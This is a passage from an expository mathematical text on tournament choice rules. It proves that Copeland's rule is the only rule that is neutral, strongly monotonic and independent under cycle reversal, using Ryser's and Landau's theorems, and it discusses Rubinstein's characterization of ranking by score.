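Horan and colleagues applied May's conditions to more than two alternatives, using their milder form of positive responsiveness and adding Nash independence, which requires that removing losing alternatives does not change the set of winners. If voters are never indifferent and there is always a Condorcet winner, the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and Nash independence is the one that selects the Condorcet winner. With an even number of voters, this result requires a slightly stronger form of responsiveness that also covers changes by several voters at once.

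The conditions become inconsistent once we also allow elections that have no Condorcet winner but would have one if a single alternative were raised on a single ballot. This holds when there are at least three voters and three alternatives, and at least four of one or the other. If voters may be indifferent between alternatives, three of each are enough.

The proof is short for four voters with these ballots:

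- voters 1 and 4: x, y, z
- voter 2: y, z, x
- voter 3: z, x, y

Here x beats y by three votes to one, y beats z by three to one, and x and z tie.

Suppose first that only one alternative wins. Since there is no Condorcet winner, some other alternative beats or ties it in a direct comparison. If we remove the third alternative, the winner still wins alone by Nash independence, but May's theorem requires the other alternative to win or tie. So there are at least two winners.

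Next suppose that z is one of the winners. If voter 1 moves z to the top, positive responsiveness makes z the only winner, and by Nash independence z still wins alone after x is removed. But y and z now have two supporters each, so by May's theorem they should tie. Hence z cannot be a winner in the original election, which leaves x and y. If z is removed, both must still win, even though x beats y three to one.

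Copeland's rule satisfies anonymity and neutrality but not the other two conditions. It fails one because a change on one ballot may leave every match result unchanged, and the other because removing losers can change the winners. In the four-alternative example, the rule selects a and b, but if c and d are removed, it selects only a.

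## Independence under cycle reversal

For four alternatives, only three rules satisfy neutrality and strong monotonicity. They select {a, b}, {a} and {b} from the four-alternative example. Only one of them also satisfies independence under cycle reversal. This axiom concerns directed cycles, which are lists of three or more different alternatives in which each beats the next and the last beats the first.

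Let C be a directed cycle in a tournament T, and let T<sub>C</sub> be the tournament in which every comparison along C has the opposite result and all other matches end as before. A choice rule S satisfies the axiom if, for every T and every such C,

S(T<sub>C</sub>) = S(T).

Reversing a cycle changes only the results of matches between neighbors on the cycle. For example, four alternatives in a cycle play six matches among themselves, and the reversal changes four of these results.

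Reversing a cycle does not change any alternative's score. Each member of the cycle initially beats the next member and loses to the previous one. The reversal swaps these two results, so each member still has the same number of victories. Alternatives outside the cycle keep all their results. Copeland's rule depends only on the scores, so it satisfies the axiom.

### Two reversals in the four-alternative example

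The example has two three-cycles. In one, a beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. In the other, a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a. Reversing one or the other gives these tournaments:

| | Original | After reversing a, c, d | After reversing a, b, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a beats | b, c | b, d | c, d |
| b beats | c, d | c, d | a, c |
| c beats | d | a | d |
| d beats | a | c | b |
| Copeland | a, b | a, b | a, b |
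| Top cycle | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d |
| Uncovered set | a, b, d | a, b, c | a, b, d |
| Slater | a | a | b |

Reversing the cycle formed by a, c and d changes the uncovered set. Now d beats only c, and b beats both c and d, so b covers d. Nothing covers c any longer, because c beats a, and neither b nor d, the alternatives that beat c, beats a. The uncovered set gains c and loses d, although each still has one victory.

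Reversing the cycle formed by a, b and d changes Slater's winner from a to b. The order b, a, c, d now contradicts only d's victory over b, while any order that puts a first contradicts at least two results. Each of the two rules passes one of these tests and fails the other, so both violate the axiom.

Reversing the cycle a, c, d has the same effect as swapping the names c and d, and reversing a, b, d has the same effect as swapping a and b. Neutrality requires the same swap in the winning set, while independence under cycle reversal requires the set to stay the same. A rule that satisfies both axioms therefore selects both a and b or neither, and likewise for c and d. Of the three remaining rules, only Copeland's does this.

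*Tournament limits* (2016) points out that in larger tournaments, reversing a cycle usually does more than rename the alternatives. In the earlier five-alternative tournament, where e is added to the example, beats b and loses to the rest, the uncovered set is {a, b, c, d}. If we reverse the cycle in which b beats d, d beats e, and e beats b, then a covers b and the uncovered set shrinks to {a, c, d}. Renaming can't change the number of uncovered alternatives, so these two tournaments are not renamings of each other, and neutrality does not require any relation between their winners. Independence under cycle reversal requires the winners to be the same in both.

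### Ryser's theorem

Reversing a cycle preserves every alternative's score. Conversely, if every alternative has the same score in T as in T′, we can turn T into T′ by reversing three-cycles one after another. Herbert Ryser proved this in 1964, though *Arc reversals of cycles in orientations of G vertex-multiplications* (2021) attributes the theorem to both Ryser and Waldrop.

The theorem compares each alternative's score in one tournament with the same alternative's score in the other. Grinberg (2026), in *Errata for "Topics on Tournaments"*, recommends stating this explicitly, because writers often sort the scores and drop the names. The renamed example from the section on neutrality has the same sorted scores as the original: 2, 2, 1 and 1. But b has two victories in the original and one in the renamed version, so no series of cycle reversals leads from one to the other.

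The proof follows Akin's *Rock, Paper, Scissors, Etc* (2018). It first shows that the matches on which T and T′ differ split into directed cycles, and then shows that three-cycle reversals can reverse any cycle.

**Splitting the differences into cycles.** Each alternative has the same score in T and T′. In going from T to T′, it loses its victories in the matches whose results differ and gains a victory for each of its defeats in them. So among these matches, it has as many victories as defeats in T.

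We start from any marked match and move from the winner to the loser. The loser has a marked defeat and therefore also a marked victory, so we can move on to an alternative it beat in a marked match, and so on. Because there are finitely many alternatives, we eventually return to one we have already visited, which closes a directed cycle. We then remove the marks from the matches on this cycle. Each alternative on the cycle loses one marked victory and one marked defeat, so the numbers still balance, and we can repeat the procedure until no marks remain. The cycles may share alternatives but not matches, so reversing one leaves the others intact. Reversing them all, one at a time, gives T′.

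**Reversing a long cycle.** Suppose x<sub>1</sub> beats x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> beats x<sub>3</sub>, and so on up to x<sub>k</sub>, which beats x<sub>1</sub>, with k at least 4. The match between x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> is a chord, meaning that it connects two members that are not neighbors on the cycle. What we do depends on its result:

- If x<sub>1</sub> beats x<sub>3</sub>, we can skip x<sub>2</sub> and still have a cycle, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>, …, x<sub>k</sub>. Reverse this shorter cycle. Now x<sub>3</sub> beats x<sub>1</sub>, so x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub> is a three-cycle, and we reverse that too.
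- If x<sub>3</sub> beats x<sub>1</sub>, then x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub> is already a three-cycle. Reverse it first. Now x<sub>1</sub> beats x<sub>3</sub>, and we reverse the shorter cycle x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>, …, x<sub>k</sub>.

Either way, the chord changes direction twice and ends as it began, while every match on the original cycle changes once. Reversing a cycle of length k therefore has the same effect as reversing a three-cycle and a cycle of length k − 1. We repeat this step until the remaining cycle has three members, so a cycle of length k takes k − 2 three-cycle reversals in all. This completes the proof.

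The four-alternative example also contains the four-cycle a, b, c, d. Alternative a beats c on the chord between them, so we first reverse the three-cycle a, c, d, which gives the middle tournament in the table. There a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, and reversing this three-cycle completes the reversal of the four-cycle.

Restricting the axiom to three-cycles would not change which rules satisfy it. Reversing a longer cycle is equivalent to reversing a series of three-cycles, so if a rule's winners stay the same whenever a three-cycle is reversed, they also stay the same whenever a longer cycle is.

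### How far apart two tournaments can be

If T and T′ differ in d matches, and these split into c cycles, the proof turns T into T′ with d − 2c three-cycle reversals. The same matches can sometimes be split in several ways, and more cycles mean fewer reversals. Akin proves that the largest possible c gives the fewest reversals that can turn T into T′, a result he credits to his colleague Pat Hooper.

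His example has nine alternatives, numbered 0 to 8, and two tournaments that differ in twelve matches. Nine of these form the cycle 0, 1, 2, …, 8, and the other three form the cycle 6, 3, 0. Reversing the two cycles separately takes 7 + 1 = 8 steps. But the twelve matches also split into three four-cycles:

- 0, 1, 2, 3
- 3, 4, 5, 6
- 6, 7, 8, 0

Each of these takes two steps, for a total of six. Starting with the three-cycle takes longer. Although it corrects three matches at once, it leaves the nine-cycle, which needs seven more steps.

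The proof also gives a way to count the tournaments with the same scores as T. Every such tournament comes from T by reversing a set of matches that splits into cycles, and different sets give different tournaments. In the four-alternative example there are four such sets: the empty set, each of the two three-cycles, and the four-cycle. We cannot reverse both three-cycles at once because they share the victory of d over a. So exactly four tournaments give a and b two victories each and c and d one each.

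*Coxeter interchange graphs* (Kolesnik, Mitchell and Przybyłowski, 2023) studies a network, defined by Brualdi and Li, in which two tournaments are connected if reversing a single three-cycle turns one into the other. For the four tournaments here, the network is a square, with the original tournament and the version with its four-cycle reversed at opposite corners. Ryser proved that such a network is connected whatever the scores.

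### Winners that depend only on scores

A choice rule satisfies independence under cycle reversal exactly when its winners depend only on the alternatives' scores. Reversing a cycle preserves every score, so it cannot change the winners under a rule that depends only on scores. Conversely, if each alternative has the same score in two tournaments, then by Ryser's theorem a series of cycle reversals turns one tournament into the other. A rule that satisfies the axiom keeps the same winners at each step, so it selects the same winners from both tournaments.

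The same equivalence appears in computer science. In *The Power of the Score Sequence of a Tournament*, Ghosh, Kuchlous and colleagues (2026) prove that a question about a tournament can be answered from its scores alone exactly when reversing a cycle never changes the answer. They are interested in saving memory. A program that reads the results of a huge tournament one by one can answer any such question by keeping only a single running count for each alternative.

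For four named alternatives, the 64 tournaments fall into 38 groups with the same scores. Each of the 24 straight orders forms its own group. The 24 versions of the four-alternative example form six groups of four. The remaining 16 tournaments form eight pairs, and the two tournaments in each pair differ only in the direction of a three-cycle. A rule that satisfies the axiom chooses one of 15 possible winning sets for each group, so there are 15<sup>38</sup> such rules, or about 5 × 10<sup>44</sup>. Many of them depend on the alternatives' names, including Bouyssou's rule that divides an alternative's victories minus defeats by its number. With a, b, c and d numbered 1 to 4, this rule selects only a from the four-alternative example, although b has as many victories.

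Adding neutrality rules this out. Suppose that x and y have the same score in T, and let σ swap their names. Each alternative then has the same score in σ(T) as in T, so independence under cycle reversal gives

S(σ(T)) = S(T).

By neutrality, S(σ(T)) is also σ(S(T)), the set of old winners with x and y swapped. So swapping x and y does not change the winning set, and the set must contain both of these equal-scoring alternatives or neither.

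This goes further than the symmetry argument from the section on neutrality, which applies only when some renaming preserves every result. For example, in the seven-alternative tournament with equal scores but only three symmetries, a neutral rule may leave some alternatives unchosen, but if it also satisfies independence under cycle reversal, it must choose all seven.

A rule that satisfies both axioms only has to decide, for each sorted list of scores, which scores win. Four alternatives have four possible lists:

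| Scores | Different scores | Possible choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4 | 15 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 3 |

This leaves 15 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 405 of the 2,025 neutral rules. They include the rule that selects the alternatives with the lowest score, since neither axiom requires a rule to favor winning matches over losing them.

### Landau's condition and the top cycle

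The definition of the top cycle refers to who beats whom and never mentions scores, but the scores determine it. To see why, take any set of k alternatives. They play k(k − 1)/2 matches among themselves, and each of these adds one victory to the set's total score. All the set's other victories are over outsiders, so

victories over outsiders = total score of the set − k(k − 1)/2.

This number cannot be negative. If we write the scores of all m alternatives in increasing order as s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>, …, s<sub>m</sub>, it follows that

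s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> + … + s<sub>k</sub> ≥ k(k − 1)/2 for every k,

with equality for k = m, because the set of all alternatives has no outsiders to beat. This is Landau's condition, from a 1953 paper on dominance in animal societies. Landau also proved the converse, that any list of whole numbers satisfying it is the score list of some tournament.

Equality for some k smaller than m means that the k lowest-scoring alternatives beat none of the others, so all the others beat them. We find the top cycle, the smallest set that beats everything outside it, by taking the largest k below m that gives equality and removing the k lowest-scoring alternatives. If there is no such k, the top cycle contains every alternative. Ties in score cause no ambiguity, because each of the k alternatives has at most k − 1 victories and each of the others has at least k.

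Suppose, for example, that seven alternatives have scores 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5 and 5:

| k | Sum of the k lowest scores | k(k − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 11 | 10 |
| 6 | 16 | 15 |
| 7 | 21 | 21 |

The last equality before k = 7 is at k = 4, so the top cycle consists of the three alternatives with five victories. In the four-alternative example, the sums are 1, 2, 4 and 6, compared with 0, 1, 3 and 6. These are equal only at k = 4, so all four alternatives belong to the top cycle.

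The top cycle therefore satisfies independence under cycle reversal. Gaspers and Mnich describe how every tournament splits into layers. Each alternative beats everything in the layers below its own, and within a layer every alternative can reach every other along a chain of victories. Landau's inequalities hold with equality exactly at the layer boundaries, so the scores determine every layer, including those below the top cycle.

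The scores thus determine whether one alternative can reach another along a chain of victories, but not how many steps it takes, which is why the uncovered set behaves differently from the top cycle. In the original example, c needs three steps to reach b. Reversing the cycle through a, c and d reduces this to two, because c then beats a directly.

### Counting upsets by their distance

The formula for victories over outsiders also clarifies how Slater's rule differs from Copeland's. In any ordering of the alternatives, a result is an upset if the lower alternative beats the higher one. Slater's rule is based on the orderings with the fewest upsets. Ghosh and colleagues cite a theorem of Barbero, Paul and Pilipczuk that ordering the alternatives by Copeland score minimizes a weighted total, in which each upset counts as many times as the number of places separating the two alternatives, so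 that an upset between neighbors counts once.

To prove it, we draw a line below the kth place. The top k alternatives play k(m − k) matches against those below the line, and the upsets across the line are the matches they lose. By the formula, their victories across the line equal their total score minus k(k − 1)/2, so the upsets are fewest when the top k have the highest scores. Ordering the alternatives by score therefore minimizes the upsets across every line at once. An upset between alternatives j places apart crosses j lines, so the sum of the upsets over all the lines is the weighted total.

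In the four-alternative example, the order a, b, c, d has one upset, between alternatives three places apart. The order b, a, c, d has two, one between neighbors and one between alternatives two places apart. Slater's rule chooses the order with one upset and so selects a. When upsets are weighted by distance, both orders total 3, so a and b tie, as they do under Copeland's rule.

Ordering by score is also not too bad by Slater's standard. Coppersmith and others proved that it never produces more than five times the minimum number of upsets.

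### Open paths and deleted cycles

The axiom would be far too strong if it also covered paths that are not cycles. Suppose x beats y and y beats z. Reversing these two results gives x one fewer win and z one more, while y's score stays the same. According to an exercise in *An introduction to graph theory* (2023), such reversals can turn any tournament into a linear order.

Path reversals can also rearrange a straight order. Let x, y and z be neighbors in it, from top to bottom. Reversing the path from x through y to z produces a cycle in which x beats z, z beats y, and y beats x. Reversing the path from x through z to y then gives the order y, z, x. A rule unaffected by such reversals would select the same winners from both orders, and if it were also neutral, x, y and z would have to win or lose together. This holds for any three neighbors, so with three or more alternatives, a neutral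 rule unaffected by path reversals would select every alternative from every tournament.

Reversing a cycle also differs from deleting it. If we deleted the results of the cycle a, c, d from the four-alternative example, three pairs would have no result. The remainder would not be a tournament, so a choice rule would not have to select anything from it. Van den Brink and Gilles (2006) raise this problem in *The Outflow Ranking Method for Weighted Directed Graphs* for a related axiom of Bouyssou's. That axiom allows cycles to be added or deleted, so it needs a framework with ties or margins.

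A rule can also satisfy the reversal axiom without ignoring cycles. One such rule selects the top alternative when the tournament has no cycles and selects every alternative otherwise. It satisfies the axiom because reversing a cycle leaves a cycle in the tournament, so the rule still selects every alternative. But if d beats a, b and c, and these three form a cycle, the rule selects all four alternatives even though d is the Condorcet winner.

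A rule can even depend on the number of three-cycles, because this number also follows from the scores. Three alternatives that do not form a cycle include exactly one that beats the other two. An alternative with score s beats the other two in s(s − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of alternatives it beats. Summing these counts over all alternatives and subtracting the sum from the total number of triples gives the number of three-cycles. In the four-alternative example, there are four triples, and a and b each beat the other two alternatives in one of them, so the remaining two are the three-cycles that we reversed.

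## Why the three axioms together single out Copeland's rule

With four alternatives, we could find the rules that satisfy all three axioms by going through the four types of tournament and eliminating the rest. There are 12 types with five alternatives and 56 with six, so this soon becomes impractical. But the result is the same for any number of alternatives:

**Theorem.** A choice rule is neutral, strongly monotonic and independent under cycle reversal if and only if it is Copeland's rule.

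We already know that Copeland's rule satisfies the three axioms. What remains is to show that no other rule does.

The theorem goes back to Henriet, who characterized Copeland's rule in 1985 for complete relations, in which two alternatives may tie. Moulin describes Henriet's result as based on invariance when a cycle is reversed. Yonta Mekuko, Moyouwou and colleagues explain in *An axiomatic derivation of Condorcet-consistent social decision rules* (2021) that Henriet's rules choose from every subset of the alternatives, not just the whole set. Bouyssou later used the three axioms used here to prove a version for preferences that come in degrees.

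A theorem about a larger class of relations does not automatically hold for tournaments, because a rule for tournaments has to satisfy the axioms in fewer cases, so more rules might satisfy them. A proof for the larger class can also go from one tournament to another through relations with ties or fractional strengths, as Bouyssou's does. The proof given here uses his idea of swapping two alternatives, but every step leads from one tournament to another.

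### An example with four alternatives

Suppose a rule satisfies the three axioms and selects d from the four-alternative example, perhaps along with others. Alternative a has one more victory than d. In three steps, we can make a and d trade places while d remains a winner:

1. Since a beats c, c beats d, and d beats a, we can reverse this cycle. The winners stay the same, so d still wins, but it now loses its match against a.
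2. We turn this defeat into a victory. By strong monotonicity, d becomes the only winner.
3. Since a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a, we can reverse this cycle too. Again the winners stay the same, so d is still the only one.

| Match | Winner at the start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | a | a | a | b |
| a–c | a | c | c | c |
| a–d | d | a | d | a |
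| b–c | b | b | b | b |
| b–d | b | b | b | d |
| c–d | c | d | d | d |

The last column is the original tournament with the names a and d swapped. For instance, a originally beat b and c, and now d does. Since d alone wins in the last column, neutrality implies that a alone wins in the original tournament. This contradicts the assumption that d was a winner there, so the rule cannot select d.

Step 1 is needed because d beats a at the start, so the result of their match cannot be changed in d's favor. Reversing the cycle makes d beat c but lose to a, and the result against a can then be changed back in d's favor.

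### The proof for any number of alternatives

Let S be a rule that satisfies the three axioms. Suppose S selects b from a tournament T, although another alternative, a, has k ≥ 1 more victories than b. Let T\* be T with the names a and b swapped. We will turn T into T\* by reversing cycles and changing b's defeat by a into a victory, which has to happen k times.

**Finding the differences.** The match between a and b has opposite results in T and T\*. Matches that involve neither a nor b have the same result in both. The remaining matches are those of a and b against each third alternative c:

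| Results in T | Do they differ in T\*? | Path |
|---|---|---|
| c beats a and b | No | – |
| a and b beat c | No | – |
| a beats c, c beats b | Both do | from a through c to b |
| b beats c, c beats a | Both do | from b through c to a |

The match between a and b is a one-step path that starts at its winner. So the matches on which T and T\* differ consist of paths between a and b, no two of which share a match.

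Each path from a to b begins with a victory for a that has no counterpart among b's victories, and each path from b to a begins with such a victory for b. All their other victories are over alternatives that both of them beat. Therefore

number of paths from a to b − number of paths from b to a = k.

We pair each path from b to a with a path from a to b. Each pair forms a directed cycle of three or four alternatives, and reversing this cycle reverses both paths. This leaves k paths from a to b unpaired.

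**Reversing the remaining paths.** If one of these paths is the match between a and b, we simply turn b's defeat into a victory. For a path from a through c to b, we need one such change and one cycle reversal, in an order that depends on who currently wins the match between a and b:

- If b beats a, then a, c, b is a cycle. We reverse it, so that b loses to a, and then turn this defeat into a victory.
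- If a beats b, we first turn this defeat of b into a victory. Now a, c, b is a cycle, and we reverse it.

In both cases, c now beats a and b beats c, as in T\*, and the result between a and b is unchanged.

These steps turn T into T\*. Reversing a cycle never changes the winners, so b is still a winner when one of its defeats first becomes a victory. From then on, b is the only winner. Hence S(T\*) = {b}, and by neutrality S(T) = {a}, which contradicts the assumption that S selects b from T.

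S therefore never selects an alternative with fewer victories than another, so it selects only Copeland winners. It must select at least one of them, and we saw in the previous section that a neutral rule satisfying independence under cycle reversal treats alternatives with equal scores alike. So S selects all the Copeland winners, which makes it Copeland's rule.

The proof also covers tournaments without cycles. Suppose the rule selects c from the order a, b, c, d, in which each alternative beats all those after it. Alternative a has two more victories than c and two paths to c, one direct and one through b. We first let c beat a, which creates a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Reversing the cycle makes c lose to a again, and we turn this defeat into a victory too. This gives the order c, b, a, d, with c as the only winner. By neutrality, a must be the only winner in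 the original order, so the rule cannot have selected c.

In Bouyssou's version, each comparison has a strength between 0 and 1. He first improves b's result against a as far as possible. If a still has the higher score, he makes a small adjustment along a cycle through a third alternative, which shifts part of a's advantage into its comparison with b. He can then improve b's result against a again, and he repeats these steps until a and b have swapped scores. In a tournament, the adjustments have to be whole matches.

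### A milder condition is enough

In the proof, b only turns defeats by a into victories, so a weaker condition than strong monotonicity is enough. If a winner turns a defeat into a victory, it must remain a winner, and the opponent it now beats must not be a winner. Horan and colleagues use a similar condition for ballots.

With this condition, b remains a winner throughout, and after the last change in b's favor, a is not a winner. Later cycle reversals preserve this, so S selects b but not a from T\*. By neutrality, S selects a but not b from T, again a contradiction. So Copeland's rule is also the only rule that satisfies neutrality, independence under cycle reversal and the milder condition.

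This weakens one objection to strong monotonicity, that an extra victory over a weak opponent should not displace other winners whose own results have not changed. The milder condition excludes only the opponent that has just lost. Anyone who accepts it and the other two axioms must still accept Copeland's rule.

The top cycle does not satisfy even the milder condition. If c beats a instead of losing to it in the four-alternative example, a still beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a, so all four alternatives, including a, remain in the top cycle.

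### The smallest rule with plain monotonicity

If we require only monotonicity, other rules also satisfy the axioms, but all of them select every Copeland winner. Suppose that S is neutral, monotonic and independent under cycle reversal, that it selects b from T, and that a has at least as many victories as b. The same steps turn T into T\*, and b remains a winner throughout. Neutrality then implies that a wins in T.

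So whenever an alternative wins, every alternative with at least as many victories wins too. Since at least one alternative must win, all the Copeland winners do. Copeland's rule is therefore the smallest rule that satisfies these three axioms, meaning its winners also win under every other such rule. Bouyssou states this and the result for strong monotonicity as two parts of one theorem.

Each of these rules therefore has a cutoff in every tournament and selects exactly the alternatives whose scores reach it. The cutoff can depend on the whole list of scores. For the top cycle, it is 5 in a seven-alternative tournament with scores 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5 and 5.

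Another such rule, adapted from an example of Bouyssou's, selects every alternative that is at most one victory behind the leader. It is monotonic because when a winner gains a victory, no other alternative's score rises. But in a straight order, it selects the top two alternatives, so a Condorcet winner may not be the only alternative selected.

With four alternatives, there are four possible cutoffs for a straight order and two for each of the other three score lists, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. Not all of them are monotonic. For example, a monotonic rule that selects everything from a straight order must also select everything from the four-alternative example. If the last alternative in the order beats the first instead of losing to it, the order becomes that example, with the last alternative as d. Since d has only gained a victory, it must still be selected, and so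 must the others, which each have at least as many victories as d. Similar checks leave 17 rules.

| Axioms | Rules for four alternatives |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | 2,025 |
| Neutrality, independence under cycle reversal | 405 |
| Neutrality, monotonicity | 63 |
| Neutrality, monotonicity, independence under cycle reversal | 17 |
| Neutrality, strong monotonicity | 3 |
| Neutrality, strong monotonicity, independence under cycle reversal | 1 |

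Only three of the 17 rules always select the Condorcet winner alone when one exists: Copeland's rule, the top cycle, and a rule that selects all four alternatives when three of them form a cycle and each beats the fourth, but otherwise agrees with the top cycle.

The result for plain monotonicity also bears on Moulin's objection to Copeland's rule, the tournament of thirteen alternatives in which the only Copeland winner loses to its three strong rivals. Relaxing strong monotonicity to monotonicity lets some of the rivals win as well, but a rule can exclude the Copeland winner only by violating neutrality, monotonicity or independence under cycle reversal. Independence under cycle reversal is the natural one to question, since it prevents a rule's choice from depending on which opponents an alternative has beaten.

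### What happens without each axiom

None of the three axioms in the theorem follows from the other two. For each axiom, there is a rule that violates it and satisfies the others:

| Rule | Neutrality | Strong monotonicity | Independence under cycle reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland's, with ties broken alphabetically | No | Yes | Yes |
| Top cycle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copeland's, with ties broken by the scores of beaten opponents | Yes | Yes | No |

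The rule that breaks ties among Copeland winners alphabetically is strongly monotonic because it always selects a Copeland winner. It is also independent of cycle reversal, since reversing a cycle changes neither the alternatives' scores nor their names. But as we saw in the section on neutrality, no fixed tie-breaking order is neutral, so this rule isn't either.

The **top cycle** satisfies neutrality because its definition does not mention names, and it satisfies independence under cycle reversal because the scores determine its members. It violates strong monotonicity because, in the one-flip test from the section on monotonicity, d gains a victory but still shares first place with a and b.

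**Ties broken by the scores of beaten opponents.** The section on monotonicity used this rule as an example of one that is neutral and strongly monotonic. It compares Copeland winners by the total score of the alternatives they beat, which Brandt and colleagues call a "second-order" Copeland score. Reversing the cycle a, b, d in the four-alternative example changes its choice from a to b:

| | Original | After reversing a, b, d |
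|---|---|---|
| a beats | b, c | c, d |
| Total for a | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| b beats | c, d | a, c |
| Total for b | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

Each alternative still has the same number of victories, but b, the other high-scoring alternative, now beats a. Brandt and colleagues note that one can repeat the calculation, using the new totals as scores each time. This process converges to a rule that some writers call the Kendall-Wei method.

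These examples also work with more than four alternatives if we add alternatives that lose to all the original ones. With only three alternatives, however, neutrality and strong monotonicity already give Copeland's rule, so independence under cycle reversal follows from them. Neutrality forces a three-way tie in a cycle, and together with strong monotonicity it makes the top alternative the only winner in a straight order.

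Bouyssou uses different rules to show that his axioms are independent. The one that violates his cycle axiom squares the strength of each comparison before adding up the differences. In a tournament, every strength is 0 or 1, which squaring does not change, so the rule is the same as Copeland's. It therefore cannot show that the cycle axiom is necessary for tournaments, though it does for preferences that come in degrees.

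### The corresponding theorem for rankings

Moulin describes Henriet's theorem as a result about ranking alternatives by their scores. For a ranking rule, neutrality and independence under cycle reversal apply to the whole ranking, and strict monotonicity replaces strong monotonicity. Strict monotonicity requires that an alternative that wins an extra match end up strictly above every alternative it had tied with or ranked above. Ranking by score is the only ranking rule that satisfies all three axioms.

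Suppose that a has more victories than b, but b ranks above a or level with it. When we turn T into T\*, which is T with a and b exchanged, b moves strictly above a and stays there. By neutrality, a must then be strictly above b in T, which is a contradiction. If a and b have equal scores, cycle reversals alone turn T into T\*, so the ranking stays the same. Neutrality also requires a and b to trade places in the ranking, so they must be level.

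Bouyssou (1992), in *Ranking methods based on valued preference relations*, gives a shorter argument for alternatives with different scores. If a has the higher score, he worsens a's results or improves b's until their scores are equal, so a and b must be level. Undoing these changes puts a strictly above b. To show that a ranks above c in the four-alternative example, we first let b beat a. Then a and c have one victory each, so they are level. Restoring a's victory over b moves a strictly above c.

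This argument does not work for choice rules. After b beats a, b is a Condorcet winner, and a and c can be equal simply because both lose. Strong monotonicity for choice rules applies only to winners, so it does not determine what happens when a beats b again. The proof for choice rules therefore starts with a winner and keeps it a winner at every step.

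## Rankings and the independence of irrelevant matches

Ranking by score also follows from an axiom unrelated to cycles. In 1980, five years before Henriet's paper, Ariel Rubinstein proved that ranking by score is the only ranking rule that is neutral, positively responsive and independent of irrelevant matches. Independence means that the order of two players depends only on the matches in which at least one of them played.

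Suppose that x has the same result against every opponent in two tournaments T and T′, and so does y. A ranking rule is independent of irrelevant matches if it then orders x and y the same way in both. Positive responsiveness is the condition on rankings we called strict monotonicity, under which an extra victory breaks ties in a player's favor. Singleton and Booth (2021), in *Rankings for Bipartite Tournaments via Chain Editing*, point out that this condition also prevents a player from overtaking anyone by losing a match on purpose.

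With n players, 2n − 3 of the n(n − 1)/2 matches involve x or y. For four players that is five matches out of six, so only one match is irrelevant to each pair. For twenty players it is 37 out of 190. The term "irrelevant match" has another meaning in sport. Faella and Sauro (2018), in *Do all Tournaments Admit Irrelevant Matches?*, call a match irrelevant if it cannot affect the final positions of its two players.

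### Proving Rubinstein's theorem

In the four-alternative example, a and b have two victories each, and the only match irrelevant to their order is the one between c and d. Reversing it gives the tournament from the one-flip test, in which a, b and d form a cycle and all beat c. A neutral rule must tie a, b and d in that tournament, so a and b are also tied in the example. For c and d, the irrelevant match is the one between a and b. If we reverse it, b beats the other three, which form a cycle, so c and d are tied too.

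The same idea works for any two players x and y with equal scores. Suppose x beats y. Let P be the set of players who lose to x and beat y, and Q the set of players who lose to y and beat x. Since x also beats y and the scores are equal, Q has one more member than P.

We seat these players in a circle in the order x, P, y, Q. Then we change the matches that involve neither x nor y so that each player in the circle beats the half of the circle that comes next. The results of x and y already fit this pattern, because x beats P and y, and y beats Q. Every player outside the circle either beats both x and y or loses to both. We let those who beat both beat the whole circle, and those who lose to both lose to the whole circle.

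Rotating the circle until x sits in y's place now leaves every result unchanged. If x ranked above y, neutrality would put y above the player whose seat y takes, that player above the next, and so on around to x. Then x would rank above itself. Ranking x below y leads to the same contradiction. So x and y rank equally in the new tournament and, by independence of irrelevant matches, in the original one. Swapping the names x and y would not have been enough, because it reverses the result of their match.

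If x has more victories than y, Bouyssou's argument from the previous section applies. Once the results of matches against third players are changed so that x and y have equal scores, x and y rank equally, and undoing the changes puts x strictly above y. With three or more players, there are always enough such matches. With only two players, the proof for a single match from the section on monotonicity applies.

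The theorem needs all three axioms. Ranking by score with ties broken alphabetically violates only neutrality, and ranking all alternatives equal violates only positive responsiveness. Breaking ties by the total score of beaten opponents violates only independence of irrelevant matches. In the four-alternative example, this rule ranks a above b because their totals are 3 and 2, but if d beats c instead, both totals are 2 and a and b tie.

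### Arrow's condition

Chebotarev and Shamis (2006), in *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, describe Rubinstein's axiom as a relaxed version of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's condition requires the social ordering of any set of alternatives to depend only on how the voters order the members of that set, so the ordering of two alternatives can depend only on the voters' preferences between those two.

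Ranking by score violates this. In the four-alternative example, a and b are tied. Voter 3's ballot is d, a, b, c. If voter 3 moves a above d, then a wins all its matches and ranks above b, even though no voter has changed the order of a and b. Rubinstein's axiom allows the ranking to change because a played in the match that changed.

If we applied Arrow's condition to the tournament itself, the order of x and y could depend only on the match between them. A neutral rule would have to treat every match alike, so it would always rank the winner above the loser, always below, or always level. A three-way cycle makes the first two impossible, so the rule would have to rank everyone level in every tournament.

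Chebotarev and Shamis attribute the difficulty to the information that pairwise comparisons lose when we divide up the alternatives. Splitting the four-alternative example into {a, b} and {c, d} leaves only two of the six results. If each voter had instead given every alternative a number, the two halves would still contain all the numbers. This is why Arrow's condition suits many methods that add up individual utilities but few that start from pairwise comparisons.

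Even the relaxed axiom is strong. Singleton and Booth study tournaments between two groups, such as students and exam questions, where a student beats a question by answering it correctly. Suppose two students each answer one question correctly, and everyone else solves the first student's question while nobody else solves the second's. Independence of irrelevant matches excludes the other students' answers from the comparison, so a rule that also ignores the names of students and questions must rank the two students equally, however hard the second question is. Singleton and Booth do not regard the axiom as essential, since one may want to account for the strength of opponents.

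### How it differs from cycle reversal

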